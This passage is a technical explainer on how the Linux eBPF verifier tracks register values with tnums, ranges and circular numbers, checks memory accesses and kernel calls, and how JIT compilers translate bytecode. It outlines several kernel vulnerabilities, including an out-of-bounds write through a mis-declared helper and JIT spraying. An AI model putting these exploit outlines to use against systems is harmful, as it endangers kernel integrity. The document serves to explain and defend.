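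A single addition can make a tnum much less precise. In an example from the kernel documentation, a program reads a byte, sets bit 6 with a bitwise OR, and then adds 1. If all eight bits of the byte are ones, the addition carries into bit 8, so any of the lowest nine bits could now be 0 or 1. The tnum therefore allows 0 to 511, although the range is still 65 to 256.

Ranges also capture the results of comparisons better than tnums do. After the test `if r2 > 8 goto out`, the verifier sets the unsigned maximum to 8 on the path that continues and the minimum to 9 on the path that jumps. The tightest tnum that contains 0 to 8 has four unknown bits and goes up to 15. If r2 is an index into a nine-byte buffer, a verifier that used only the tnum would reject a safe access.

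### From one stored number to ten

The verifier acquired these descriptions one at a time, usually because it had rejected a reasonable program or accepted a dangerous one. Yu counts the numbers that it stored for each register:

| Linux version | Numbers stored | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | 1 | a constant |
| 4.9 (2016) | 2 | a signed minimum and an unsigned maximum |
| 4.14 (2017) | 6 | a signed range, an unsigned range and a tnum |
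| 5.7 (2020) | 10 | the same six, plus signed and unsigned ranges for the lower 32 bits |

Linux 4.9 introduced a range, and from 4.11 a program could pass a helper a length that varied within one, for example between 1 and 8. But the range in 4.9 mixed two ways of reading the same bits. A 64-bit register doesn't record whether its content is signed. The bits of −8 are also those of the unsigned number 2^64 − 8, and the program chooses the reading with each comparison. The following program used both readings, with r0 pointing to a one-byte map value and r1 unknown:

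```
r2 = -1
if r1 > r2 goto out      // unsigned comparison
if r1 s> 1 goto out      // signed comparison
r0 += r1
*(u8 *)(r0 + 0) = 0
```

The −1 in r2 is the largest 64-bit number when read as unsigned, so the first test never jumps and excludes nothing. The verifier still set the minimum to 0, since an unsigned number cannot be negative. The second test set the maximum to 1, which gave the verifier a range of 0 to 1, and it allowed the write. But −8 passes both tests, because it is no larger than r2 when read as unsigned and no larger than 1 when read as signed. The program could therefore write eight bytes before the map value. Attackers have exploited several later errors in the rules for tracking values.

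Linux 4.14 began tracking a register's signed and unsigned ranges separately. For the same program, the signed range now ends at 1, but the unsigned range still ends at the largest 64-bit number, so the verifier rejects the write. Linux 4.14 also introduced tnums.

Linux 5.7 added 32-bit ranges, which let the verifier record the possible values of a register's lower half. The verifier could then use the results of tests on a length stored in a C `int`, which compare only that half.

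### Making the descriptions agree

When a test narrows one of a register's five descriptions, the verifier can often use the result to narrow the others. Researchers call this "reduction". If the unsigned range is 0 to 8, no value in it has the sign bit set, so the signed range must also be 0 to 8. If a program tests that a number is below 8 as unsigned and then above 4 as signed, the verifier can conclude that it lies between 5 and 7 in both readings. Reduction does not always work. A signed range of −8 to 1 becomes two separate pieces at opposite ends of the unsigned range, and the only unsigned range that contains both is the full range.

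The verifier uses tnums and ranges to refine each other. A tnum's smallest member is its `value`, with all unknown bits at 0, and its largest is `value | mask`, so the verifier narrows the range to fit between them. It also compares the two ends of the range in binary. Any leading bits they share are the same for every number in between, so the verifier marks them as known in the tnum. Each refinement can make another possible, so the function that did this in the older verifier ran one step twice in a row and another at both the start and the end.

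Even so, the rules can leave impossible values in a register's range. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register with the range 10 to 14 and the tnum 1x0x. The tnum allows 8, 9, 12 and 13, so only 12 and 13 are possible. The verifier lowers the maximum to 13, the tnum's largest member. The new bounds, 1010 and 1101 in binary, share only their first bit, which the tnum already contains, so reduction stops at 10 to 13. The values 10 and 11 remain because the rules look only at the tnum's smallest and largest members, not at the gap between 9 and 12.

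An ideal reduction would produce 12 and 13 directly, but Vishwanathan and colleagues don't know of an efficient method for this combination of descriptions. Kernel developers have since partly solved this problem. In September 2026, Alexei Starovoitov posted a change called "Trim range ends to var_off members" (`var_off` is the kernel's name for the tnum). It moves each end of the range inwards to the nearest member of the tnum, which would turn 10 to 13 into 12 to 13.

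### Ranges on a circle

Much of the work of reduction came from unsigned and signed ranges cutting the same set of numbers in different places. Machine integers wrap around in a circle, so adding 1 to the largest unsigned 64-bit number gives 0. An unsigned range cuts the circle between that number and 0, and a signed range cuts it on the opposite side, between the largest positive number and the most negative one. A set of values that crosses a cut is split into two pieces.

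Linux 7.2 replaced the signed and unsigned ranges with circular numbers, or cnums, which describe an arc by its starting point and its size. The numbers from −8 to 1 form an arc that starts at 2^64 − 8 and has size 9, the distance between its ends. The same arc works for both signed and unsigned readings, so the verifier now keeps one arc for the whole register and one for its lower half. With the tnum's two words, that makes six stored numbers instead of ten.

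Addition becomes simple because the verifier adds the starting points and the sizes, and an arc that passes the largest number continues from 0. For `14 + len`, an arc at 0 with size 60 and an arc at 14 with size 0 give an arc at 14 with size 60. Cnums can also describe "anything except 5" as an arc that starts at 6 and wraps round to 4, whereas an ordinary range can exclude a number only at one of its ends.

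According to Yu, 327 lines of code for keeping the ranges consistent shrank to two. This slightly overstates the reduction, because the patch by Zingerman (2026) that introduced cnums added about 430 lines in three new files. The new code can also find tighter ranges. Suppose a register lies between 100 and 2^33 + 5, and its lower 32 bits lie between 10 and 20. The only numbers that satisfy both conditions are 2^32 + 10 to 2^32 + 20. According to the Linux kernel commit for cnums, the old code could not narrow the 64-bit range in this case.

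A single arc can be less precise than a signed range and an unsigned range used together. For example, a signed range of −8 to 8 and an unsigned minimum of 5 together allow only −8 to −1 and 5 to 8. The shortest arc that contains both groups runs from −8 to 8, so it also includes 0 to 4.

The change also made an older shortcut unsafe. To prune states, the verifier checks whether a saved range contains the current one, and it still did this by comparing minimums and maximums. Zingerman describes a 32-bit arc that starts just below the largest positive number, passes through all the negative ones and ends at 16. Its minimum and maximum are the smallest and largest 32-bit numbers, whether signed or unsigned. A register between 256 and 512 would therefore seem to lie inside the arc, although the arc contains none of those values, and the verifier could have skipped a path with values it had never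 checked. A model checker, a tool that searches for inputs on which code fails, had confirmed the basic cnum operations, but the mistake was in code that used them. Zingerman corrected it three days after the main change.

The cnum code had received no further commits by early September 2026, though Yu had proposed small simplifications. Reduction between cnums and tnums still exchanges only outer bounds, so it misses an arc that falls into a gap inside a tnum, as Vishwanathan and colleagues point out.

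### Branches that no run can take

Such a gap does more harm when no number fits every description. The reduction rules assume that at least one does. This is always true on a path that a real run can follow, because the register's actual value fits. But the verifier also explores impossible branches that it has failed to rule out, and there the assumption can be false.

This is how it came to reject programs belonging to Cilium, widely used networking software for clusters of containers. The Linux kernel commit with the first fix reproduces the verifier's log. Register r9 could hold only 3584 or 3840. The tnum described this exactly, with value 3584 and mask 256, and the range was 3584 to 3840. The program then made two tests:

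1. It asked whether r9 was 3584. On the path where it was not, the verifier raised the minimum to 3585 but left the tnum unchanged. Only 3840 now fitted both.
2. It asked whether r9 was 3840. This had to be true, but the verifier couldn't see that from the range, and the tnum still contained both numbers. So it explored the impossible case and lowered the maximum to 3839.

Reduction then made the range itself invalid. All numbers from 3585 to 3839 have a 0 in bit 8, the tnum's only unknown bit, so the tnum became the constant 3584. The verifier lowered the maximum to match, which left it below the minimum of 3585.

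Developers call such a malformed description an invariant violation. When the older verifier found one, it reported a bug, reset the register to "any value" and kept exploring the impossible branch. This could not by itself let a dangerous program through, since no run would follow that branch. But the verifier could find an "unsafe" access there and reject the program, or reach its limit of a million instructions. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that after a reboot the Cilium failure cut off an entire Kubernetes cluster. Fuzzers, which generate test programs automatically, had been triggering invariant violations for years. Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'fix-invariant-violation-for-single-value-tnums'* includes a message from Paul Chaignon, who co-wrote the fix, calling the Cilium violation the first he knew of in a real program.

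Earlier proofs of the verifier's rules had not revealed the problem because they showed only that the new description contains every possible value that satisfies the branch condition. On an impossible branch, no value satisfies the condition, so this is true whatever the verifier computes.

### Stepping over the gaps

The fix relies on the function `tnum_step`, which takes a tnum and a number and returns the tnum's smallest member greater than that number. The verifier uses it to determine whether a range and a tnum overlap. If the lowest number in the range is a member of the tnum, they overlap. Otherwise, the verifier calls `tnum_step` on that number and checks whether the result is within the range.

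The range 7 to 9 and the tnum x10x, which stands for 4, 5, 12 and 13, have no values in common. The tnum does not include 7, and its next member after 7 is 12, which is greater than 9. Comparing only the outer bounds would not show this, because 7 to 9 lies within 4 to 13.

The function finds the next member without trying numbers one by one. Suppose it starts from 10, or 1010, in the tnum 1x0x:

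- It copies the bits of 10 into the tnum's unknown positions, which gives 1000, or 8. That is too small.
- The highest bit where 8 and 10 differ is bit 1, which the tnum fixes at 0. No choice of lower bits can make up for it, so a higher unknown bit has to grow.
- It changes the next unknown bit above, bit 2, from 0 to 1 and clears the unknown bits below. The result is 1100, or 12.

If other fixed bits would block a carry, the function temporarily sets them to 1 so that the carry passes through to the next unknown bit, then restores them. If the copied number is already too large, the function only clears the unknown bits below the difference. Both cases take a fixed number of machine operations. Sun (2026), in a patch titled *Simplify tnum_step()*, restated the problem more compactly by subtracting the tnum's value first. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that developers used AI coding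 agents to produce the shorter implementation.

In the Cilium program, the next member of the tnum after 3585 is 3840, which is also its largest. So 3840 is the only value that fits both the range and the tnum, and the verifier can record r9 as the constant 3840 and correctly predict the result of the second test.

That fix covers ranges and tnums that share exactly one number. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a general check for whether all five descriptions have any number in common. Unlike ideal reduction, it only has to produce a yes or no. The 64-bit numbers fall into 2^32 blocks, one for each value of a register's upper half, and a range for the lower half repeats in every block. The check avoids going through them all. The 64-bit ranges leave at most two unsigned pieces, each with at most a partial block at the start, a run of complete blocks and a partial block at the end. The lower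 half can take every value in a complete block, so the check treats the whole run as one block. The 32-bit ranges also leave at most two pieces, so there are at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations, each of which needs no more than two calls to `tnum_step`.

Before splitting at a conditional jump, the modified verifier computes the new descriptions for each outcome on scratch copies. If no number fits all the descriptions for an outcome, it drops that branch. This is safe because the refinement rules are sound, so any run that took the branch would have a value that fits them all.

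Vishwanathan and colleagues tested the check on Linux 7.1-rc1, which predates cnums. They first removed the individual fixes for five known bugs from the stock kernel, which then reported invariant violations in all five test programs. The modified kernel reported none. They also put a loop of 350,000 iterations behind an impossible branch. The stock verifier followed the loop until it exceeded its budget, while the modified one accepted the program after ten instructions. In five other programs, the impossible branch led to an unsafe operation, such as an invalid write to the stack. The stock verifier rejected all five, and the modified one accepted them.

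These programs were built around a known failure, so they do not show how often it happens in practice. A larger comparison, which is more informative on that point, covered 5,563 program configurations, 3,334 from the kernel's own tests and 2,229 from Cilium's. The two verifiers gave the same verdict on every one, so no existing program became loadable. This is expected because Cilium's developers keep programs in their test suite that the stock verifier accepts. The verifiers also processed almost the same number of instructions. The check added 1.48% to the average verification time, a small overhead for protection against rare failures like the one at Cilium.

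The mainline kernel includes `tnum_step`, and developers have merged other changes to address invariant violations. In April 2026, Yu wrote on the kernel mailing list that the original program found by a fuzzer no longer caused trouble, which made further precision seem less urgent. Cnums can represent an empty set explicitly, and Vishwanathan and colleagues explain how their check would work with them. The 1.48% figure, however, applies to the older verifier with five descriptions.

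### How two registers relate

Each of these descriptions covers one register, but compilers often keep the same number in two registers, then test one and use the other. Since 2020, the verifier has recorded when one register is a copy of another, so testing either one narrows the possible values of both. Since 2024, it has also recorded when two registers differ by a constant. Suppose r6 lies between 0 and 8, and the program sets r9 = r6 + 8. If the program then checks that r6 is at most 3, the verifier narrows r9 from 8–16 to 8–11.

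A 32-bit copy such as `w7 = w6` makes only the lower halves of the two registers equal. Yu reports that Vineet Gupta proposed support for this relation and that the proposal was still under discussion in 2026.

The verifier does not track relations between registers, such as "a is no greater than b". Suppose a program reads two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 64, and exits if a > b. If it continues, b − a must lie between 0 and 64. But the test changes neither number's range, so the verifier computes a range of −64 to 64 for b − a and rejects it as an offset into a 65-byte buffer. A programmer can avoid this rejection by testing the difference itself. PREVAIL, an analyser that runs outside the kernel, tracks differences between registers but does not use tnums.

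## Checking memory accesses and calls into the kernel

A wrong number in a register cannot harm the kernel until the program uses it in an address or passes it to a kernel function. To check these uses, the verifier relies on the type that it keeps for every register. A register with an ordinary number is a scalar. `count_ports` uses six of the pointer types:

| Type | What it points to | In `count_ports` |
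|---|---|---|
| context | the structure that describes the event | `ctx` |
| packet | bytes of the packet | `data`, `tcp` |
| packet end | the first byte after the packet | `end` |
| stack | the program's own 512 bytes | the address of `port` |
| map value or null | an entry in a map, or nothing | `count` before the test |
| map value | an entry in a map | `count` after the test |

According to *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021), the register used for any memory access must hold a non-null pointer that points inside the object it came from.

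To apply the last condition, the verifier splits a pointer's distance from the start of its object into two parts. Constants that the program adds go into a fixed offset *f*, and unknown numbers go into a variable offset, for which the verifier keeps the ranges and tnum of any other number. If the variable offset lies between *lo* and *hi*, an access to *n* bytes in an object of *S* bytes is safe when

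*f* + *lo* ≥ 0 and *f* + *hi* + *n* ≤ *S*.

If the offset into a 64-byte map value can range from 0 to 60, a four-byte read always fits, but the verifier rejects an eight-byte read because it could end at byte 68.

A program may access only certain fields of the context, and each program type supplies a function that the verifier calls to check the offset and size of each access. For XDP programs, this function also makes the verifier treat the values loaded from `ctx->data` and `ctx->data_end` as packet pointers, although the C header declares both fields as 32-bit numbers. This is why `count_ports` needs the casts in its first two lines.

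### Reaching the port number

The verifier cannot know a packet's size when it checks the program, so it records how many bytes the program has shown to be present. This number starts at zero and grows when the program compares a packet pointer with the packet's end.

The first test in `count_ports` exits the program if `data + 34` is beyond `end`. If the program continues, the packet must have at least 34 bytes, so the verifier allows the reads at offsets 12, 13, 23 and 14. The program then adds `len` to the pointer to get `tcp`. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a packet pointer with a variable offset gets an identifier, which it shares with all pointers that have the same variable part. The verifier initially allows no reads through `tcp`.

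The second test compares `tcp + 4` with `end`. The fixed offset of `tcp` is 14, so the offset of `tcp + 4` is 18, and the verifier records 18 readable bytes for every pointer with this identifier. Fourteen of those bytes come before `tcp`, so the program can read `tcp[0]` to `tcp[3]`. The port is in `tcp[2]` and `tcp[3]`. If the programmer deletes the second test, the verifier rejects the first read of the port bytes with the message "invalid access to packet".

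The verifier would reject a program that made only one larger test at the start, because it discards the result of that test when the program adds `len`. A test for 78 bytes would actually make the read safe, since the header length is at most 60 and the port therefore always lies within the first 14 + 60 + 4 = 78 bytes.

The documentation also describes a limit that prevents wraparound. If a program adds a very large number to a packet pointer, the address can wrap past the end of memory to a point below the start of the packet, where it would pass the comparison with `end`. So if the added number can exceed 16 bits, the verifier does not accept later comparisons as proof that an access is safe. In `count_ports`, the number would stay small enough even without the line `len &= 0xf`, because a byte times four is at most 1,020. The program would still load without that line, but it would look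 for the port in the wrong place.

### Testing the result of the lookup

After the map lookup, `count` has the type "map value or null". The test `if (count)` creates two paths. On the path where `count` is not null, the verifier changes the type to "map value" in the register holding `count` and in any copies. The counter has eight bytes and the atomic addition writes eight bytes at offset 0, so the access fits exactly. Without the test, the verifier stops at the addition and reports "R0 invalid mem access 'map_value_or_null'".

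A program must test a pointer that may be null before doing arithmetic on it. If it could first add 8 to a null pointer, the result would be 8, which would pass the test. The verifier once failed to enforce this rule for some pointer types, an error known as CVE-2022-23222.

### The stack

The lookup takes the address of a key, so the compiler stores `port` in the program's stack, typically at `r10 - 4`. Register r10 points to the upper end of the stack, and valid offsets run from −512 to −1. The verifier rejects an eight-byte store at `r10 + 8` with the message "invalid stack off=8 size=8".

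A program must also write to a stack location before reading it, since the memory may still contain data from the kernel's earlier work. The rule also applies to stack memory that a helper reads. If `count_ports` passed a helper the address of a key it had never set, the helper would read the leftover bytes, so the verifier rejects such a program with the error "invalid indirect read from stack". Since Linux 6.3, the kernel has waived this rule for users with permission to trace the kernel, because they can read kernel memory anyway.

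Only registers r6 to r9 keep their contents across a call, so compilers often save pointers on the stack and reload them later. The verifier copies the register's whole description, including its type and offsets, into the stack slot and restores it when the program reloads the slot. It also tracks the stack byte by byte. If the program overwrites one byte of a saved pointer, the slot becomes ordinary data, and reloading it gives a scalar that the program cannot use as an address. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain that the verifier enforces alignment on the stack because a misaligned write could otherwise corrupt a saved pointer.

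The 512-byte stack limit applies to each program separately. But a second program can start while the first is inside a helper, for example if the second traces a function that the helper calls. The verifier does not add up their stack usage, so enough nested programs can overflow the kernel's own stack.

### Arenas

These rules suit buffers and counters, but they make linked data structures hard to write. To move from one list element to the next, a program must load a pointer from memory, and the verifier treats the loaded value as an unknown number.

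Linux 6.9 introduced arenas to solve this problem. An arena is a region of up to four gigabytes that a program can share with an application. The verifier does not check bounds inside it. Instead, the JIT compiler produces code that cannot reach anything else:

1. It keeps only the lower 32 bits of the pointer, which can express any offset within four gigabytes but nothing larger.
2. It adds the address at which the arena starts.
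3. It adds the constant offset from the instruction, which lies between −32,768 and 32,767. The kernel leaves unused guard areas on both sides of the arena, so even the most extreme offset lands in one of them.

A load from a page that does not exist returns zero, and a store to it has no effect. The program can therefore use any number as an arena pointer without endangering the kernel, though it may destroy its own data. (Hardware can confine a whole program in a similar way.)

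At a 2026 kernel summit, Emil Tsalapatis presented libarena, a library he hopes will provide a common memory allocator and data structures for arenas. Tux Machines reports that he also wants better debugging tools, because arena programs can have all the usual memory bugs of C.

### Calling a helper

*BRF* (2023), a paper about a tool for testing the eBPF runtime, uses socket filters to show why program types have different helpers. Almost any user could once load a socket filter, so socket filters must not call `bpf_probe_read_kernel`, which reads arbitrary kernel memory. When the verifier reaches a helper call, it looks up the helper through the program type's own lookup function and rejects the program if the helper is not available to that type.

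The verifier looks up the helper function's declaration, which kernel developers wrote by hand. The declaration for `bpf_map_lookup_elem` requires a map in r1 and a pointer to a key in r2, and the return type is a pointer to a map value or null. The map `port_count` has four-byte keys, so the verifier checks that r2 points to four readable, initialised bytes. After the call, the verifier marks r1 to r5 as unreadable and gives r0 the declared return type.

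Many helpers take a buffer and its length as two arguments. The verifier checks that the largest possible length fits in the space remaining after the pointer. Other helpers can move the packet in memory, for instance to make room for another header. After such a call, the verifier discards every packet pointer, so the program must reload `data` and `data_end` and repeat the bounds check.

### Giving back references and locks

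Some kernel functions return an object that the program has to release. The helper `bpf_sk_lookup_tcp` finds a socket and increases its reference count, which stops the kernel from freeing the socket while the program uses it. If the program never lowered the count, the kernel could never free the socket.

The verifier gives each such reference a number and attaches it to the returned pointer. The program must test the pointer for null and, if it is valid, pass it to the matching release function. After the release, the program can no longer use any copy of the pointer. If any path reaches the exit with an unreleased reference, the verifier rejects the program. The Linux kernel documentation shows this with a program that looks up a socket and then overwrites r0 with zero. The log ends with "Unreleased reference id=1, alloc_insn=7", where 7 is the number of the instruction that acquired the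 socket.

The verifier handles locks similarly. When a program takes a lock, the verifier records which memory contains it and accepts an unlock only for the same memory. In the kernel that Gbadamosi and colleagues describe, a program could hold only one lock at a time. Linux 6.15 added another kind of lock, of which a program can hold several at once. The kernel detects deadlocks on these locks at run time and returns an error, which the program has to handle.

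### From helpers to kfuncs

Helpers have a fixed interface, so kernel developers have to keep supporting a helper even if it turns out to be poorly designed. Since Linux 5.13, they have been able to let eBPF programs call ordinary kernel functions instead, known as kfuncs. The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Kernel Functions (kfuncs)* compares them to functions the kernel exports to its modules, which a maintainer may change or remove when necessary.

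When kernel developers change an internal function, they normally update all its callers in the same patch, but they can't do this for most eBPF programs, which are outside the kernel's source code. A program that calls a kfunc may therefore fail to load after a kernel upgrade. According to the documentation, kfuncs have no guarantee of stability, but most are expected to go through a period of deprecation before they are removed.

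The first kfuncs were a handful of functions for TCP congestion control. By January 2026, there were more than 304 in 37 kernel source files, according to a count by Puranjay Mohan that Starovoitov reproduces in *Merge branch 'bpf-make-kf_trusted_args-default'*. The kernel had about 280 helpers in 2024.

The verifier learns a kfunc's parameter types from BTF, which the build tools generate from the kernel's source code. If a kfunc expects a pointer to a process, the verifier rejects a pointer to a file. But C types don't say whether a pointer may be null or who has to release it, so developers add this information by hand:

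| Annotation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `KF_ACQUIRE` | the result carries a reference, which the program must release or store in a map |
| `KF_RELEASE` | the function takes a reference back |
| `KF_RET_NULL` | the result may be null |
| `KF_RCU` | the function accepts an object that the kernel will not free yet, even if its reference count has reached zero |
| `__nullable` | this argument may be null |
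| `__sz` | this argument is the size of the buffer before it |

Sometimes even the C type is too coarse to show whether an argument is safe. In the kernel documentation's example, a program has allocated a network connection but not yet initialised it. The connection's C type is equivalent to that of an initialised one, but passing it to a function that expects an initialised connection would be unsafe. Developers therefore give the uninitialised type a name ending in `___init`, and the verifier treats the two types as different.

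Kfuncs normally accept only trusted pointers to kernel objects. A pointer is trusted if the kernel passed it to the program at certain hooks, or if it came from a kfunc that acquires references. A pointer that the program reads through a trusted pointer is usually not trusted, because the kernel might free the object it points to at any moment. Developers can list exceptions for fields that stay valid as long as the object containing them does.

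Until January 2026, developers had to request this check with a flag on each kfunc. Mohan reversed the default, so a kfunc now requires trusted, non-null pointers unless its annotations allow something else. Only four existing kfuncs needed corrections, but the change broke some programs. For example, the connection-tracking function `bpf_xdp_ct_lookup` used to return an error when a program passed null for a required argument. The verifier now rejects such a program at load time.

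The new default also makes forgetting an annotation less dangerous. Previously, a missing flag could let a bad pointer into the kernel. Now a missing `__nullable` only makes the verifier reject a valid program, which a programmer will notice and report. For return values, however, a Linux kernel commit by Matt Bobrowski makes the verifier trust pointers to structures by default when kfuncs return them, because untrusted ones should be rare. If a developer forgets to mark an exception, the verifier will trust a pointer that it shouldn't.

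### When the declaration is wrong

The verifier checks a program's calls to kernel functions against those functions' declarations, but it doesn't check the functions' code or whether the declarations are accurate. All helpers, kfuncs and their declarations are therefore part of the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the safety guarantee to hold.

CVE-2026-45903 was caused by missing flags in the declarations of several helpers. When a helper writes to a buffer on the program's stack, the verifier has to discard what it had recorded about the buffer's contents. A change to the verifier made it rely on flags in the helper's declaration to determine whether the helper writes to the buffer. `MEM_WRITE` means that it does, and `MEM_RDONLY` means that it only reads. Several older declarations had neither flag, and the verifier treated those buffers as unchanged.

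The helper `bpf_snprintf`, which writes formatted text into a buffer, was one of them. In outline, a program could have exploited the error like this, with r7 pointing to an eight-byte map value:

```
*(u64 *)(r10 - 8) = 0     // the buffer contains 0
...                       // bpf_snprintf writes "A" into it
r1 = *(u64 *)(r10 - 8)    // verifier: 0     actual value: 65
r7 += r1
*(u8 *)(r7 + 0) = 1       // verifier: inside the map value
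```

The letter A has the character code 65, so on a little-endian processor the last instruction writes 65 bytes past the start of an eight-byte object. The range analysis works correctly here, but it starts from a false statement about the helper.

The missing flag could also break harmless programs. The helper that looks up a network route for an XDP program lacked it too. If a program clears the result structure, calls this helper and then tests whether a field is still zero, the verifier may conclude that it always is and remove the branch for nonzero values.

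In January 2026, Zesen Liu and three colleagues corrected the declarations of eleven helpers with a Linux kernel patch that changes fifteen lines. Five helpers write to their buffers but had no write flag, and a sixth had the read-only flag although it also writes. The other five only read, so their missing flags had been harmless. Developers had already fixed the same mistake in two other helpers, one at a time.

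NVD's *CVE-2026-45903 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, appeared in May 2026 and repeats the patch's description of "correctness issues". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45903* gives a preliminary severity of 6.7 out of 10 and lists NVD's score as 7.1. Red Hat rates the possible damage to data as high, while NVD rates it as none. The example above supports Red Hat's rating, because it ends in a write outside the map value. Red Hat also says that its default settings allow only privileged users to load eBPF programs, which limits who could attempt an attack.

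Generating types automatically does not remove this kind of error. In July 2026, developers fixed a kernel crash that occurred when an eBPF program traced certain kfuncs. These kfuncs take hidden arguments that the caller does not supply. According to a kernel mailing list message, the verifier had used the wrong BTF prototype to determine how to call them.

Even when a helper's declaration is correct, the function itself may have bugs that make calling it unsafe. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue that programs can use helpers to violate every guarantee the verifier is supposed to provide. They found that in Linux 5.18, about half of the helpers call at least thirty other functions, directly or indirectly, and about a third call at least five hundred.

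One of the most complex helper functions is `bpf_sys_bpf`, which lets a program make `bpf` system calls from inside the kernel. It takes a structure that can contain pointers. The verifier checked that the structure was in valid memory but didn't check the pointers inside it, and Jia and colleagues crashed the kernel by setting one of them to null.

Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *eBPF Security in the Wild*, collected eBPF flaws from kernel fixes, automated test reports and public vulnerability records. They attribute the largest share to the runtime, which includes helpers, maps and the kernel code around them, and smaller shares to the verifier and the JIT compiler. The data may understate the number of verifier bugs, because automated tests find crashes more easily than they find unsafe programs that the verifier has accepted.

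## Translating the checked program to machine code

After the verifier accepts a program's bytecode, the just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into the machine code that the processor runs. The verifier never examines this machine code, so a translation error can make an accepted program do something the verifier had ruled out. Administrators often cannot avoid this risk by switching the compiler off. Major Linux distributions have removed the eBPF interpreter from their kernels because compiled programs run faster and better resist attacks on speculative execution (Nelson, 2025, *Retrofitting automated verification to systems code by scaling symbolic evaluation*).

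### One instruction at a time

Linux has a separate JIT compiler for each processor family. Each compiler assigns every eBPF register a fixed location. On x86-64, for example, r0 is `rax` and r1 is `rdi`. The compiler emits a prologue that sets up the stack, then code for each bytecode instruction, and then an epilogue that restores the kernel's registers and returns. Most instructions translate one to one, according to Gbadamosi and colleagues.

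`count_ports` contains two shifts, one for the header length and one for the port number. If Clang keeps both numbers in r1, they translate like this:

```
eBPF          x86-64             bytes
r1 <<= 2      shl $0x2,%rdi      48 c1 e7 02
w1 <<= 8      shl $0x8,%edi      c1 e7 08
```

The name w1 stands for the lower 32 bits of r1, and the byte 48 selects the 64-bit form of the x86 instruction. In eBPF, a 32-bit operation also sets the upper 32 bits of the register to zero, and the verifier relies on this. An x86-64 processor does the same, so the compiler doesn't have to add an instruction to clear those bits.

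After a 32-bit addition, a 64-bit RISC-V processor instead fills the upper half of the register with copies of the result's top bit. The compiler therefore has to shift the register left by 32 bits and right again to clear the upper half. The uw-unsat repository *jitterbug* shows how omitting these shifts can lead to an out-of-bounds access. If r0 is 2^31 and r1 is 0, their 32-bit sum in eBPF is 2^31, but the RISC-V register contains 2^64 − 2^31. Suppose the program then shifts the sum right by 31 bits and uses it as an offset into a two-byte map value. The verifier allows a one-byte access because, under eBPF's rules, the offset can only be 0 or 1. On the processor, the offset is 2^33 − 1, about eight gigabytes past the start of the map value.

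### Jumps that land in the wrong place

A jump in x86 machine code gives its target as a distance in bytes, and x86 instructions vary in length, so the compiler has to know the exact size of the code in between. Linux's x86 compiler for classic BPF once got a size wrong, as Wang, Lazar and colleagues explain in *Jitk* (2014). It translated a conditional jump in BPF into two x86 jumps, a conditional one for one outcome and an unconditional one for the other. When it computed the distance for the conditional jump, it counted the unconditional jump as six bytes instead of five, so the conditional jump landed one byte past the start of its target.

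One byte is enough for an attack called JIT spraying. An attacker fills a program with instructions that load chosen constants, such as `w0 = 0xa8909090`. The verifier accepts them because loading a constant is harmless. The x86 code consists of the byte b8 followed by the constant, lowest byte first. If a jump lands one byte late, the processor divides the same bytes differently:

```
as intended:     b8 90 90 90 a8 | b8 90 90 90 a8
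one byte late:      90 | 90 | 90 | a8 b8 | 90 | 90 | 90 | ...
```

The byte 90 is an instruction that does nothing. The pair a8 b8 is a harmless test instruction. Because the processor reads b8 as part of that test, it stays misaligned with the intended instructions and continues into the next constant. The attacker can replace each group of three 90s with up to three bytes of other instructions, which the verifier has not checked as code.

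The kernel's countermeasure is constant blinding. It draws a random number R for each constant and replaces the load with three instructions:

```
ax = 0xa8909090 ^ R
ax ^= R
w0 = ax
```

`ax` is an internal register that programs cannot name. The two exclusive-or operations cancel out, so `w0` receives the right value, but the machine code contains only numbers that the attacker could not predict. Blinding makes programs longer and slower, so it is off by default. An administrator can use the `bpf_jit_harden` setting to enable it for unprivileged users' programs or for all programs. Blinding makes a misdirected jump harder to exploit but does not correct it.

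A later bug, CVE-2021-29154, also involved jump distances. An unconditional x86 jump takes two bytes if its target is near and five if it is far. The compiler needs the distance to choose the size, but the distance depends on the sizes of other jumps. It therefore translates the whole program in repeated passes until the total size stops changing. For backward jumps, it calculated the distance using the target's position from the current pass but the jump's own position from the previous one. With these wrong distances, one jump could grow by three bytes while another shrank by three. The total size stayed the same, so the compiler stopped, although the code between the two jumps had moved. Other jumps into that code then missed their targets.

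In *Linux kernel incorrect computation of branch displacements in BPF JIT compiler*, Krysiuk (2021) reported exploits for 64-bit and 32-bit x86 that let an unprivileged user run arbitrary code in the kernel. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-29154 Detail*, the bug affected Linux up to version 5.11.12. Kernel developers kept the algorithm but added a check that makes the compiler reject any program for which the positions have not settled.

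### What a correct compiler preserves

Nelson reviewed the history of five Linux JIT compilers from May 2014 to April 2020 and found 41 commits that fixed 82 translation bugs. Such bugs often depend on a quirk of one processor. On 32-bit Arm, for example, a right shift with the constant 0 means a shift by 32. The compiler translated an eBPF shift by zero into this instruction, which cleared the register instead of leaving it unchanged. The kernel's tests missed this case. A proof can cover every register value and every constant, but it requires an exact definition of a correct translation.

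Nelson's definition requires the machine code to return the same value as the bytecode it came from, and to make the same memory accesses and kernel calls, in the same order and with the same arguments. The machine code must also restore the registers that have to be unchanged when it returns to the kernel.

Because the compilers translate one instruction at a time, a proof can do the same. Let *S* be a state of the eBPF machine and *T* a state of the processor, and write *S* ~ *T* if they match. Matching means, among other things, that each eBPF register has the same value as the place that stands for it in the processor. The condition for each instruction is:

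If *S* ~ *T* and the eBPF instruction takes *S* to *S′*, then the emitted code takes *T* to some *T′* with *S′* ~ *T′*, and both make the same accesses and calls.

The prologue must create a matching initial state, and the epilogue must turn the final state into the right return value. Nelson proved with the Lean theorem prover that these conditions together imply the whole program is correct. The RISC-V addition without its two extra shifts violates one of these conditions, because the states match before it but r0 differs afterwards.

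The definition covers only safe programs. If the verifier wrongly accepts an unsafe one, even a perfect compiler will translate it faithfully, so the verifier's rules need separate proofs.

### Compilers with proofs

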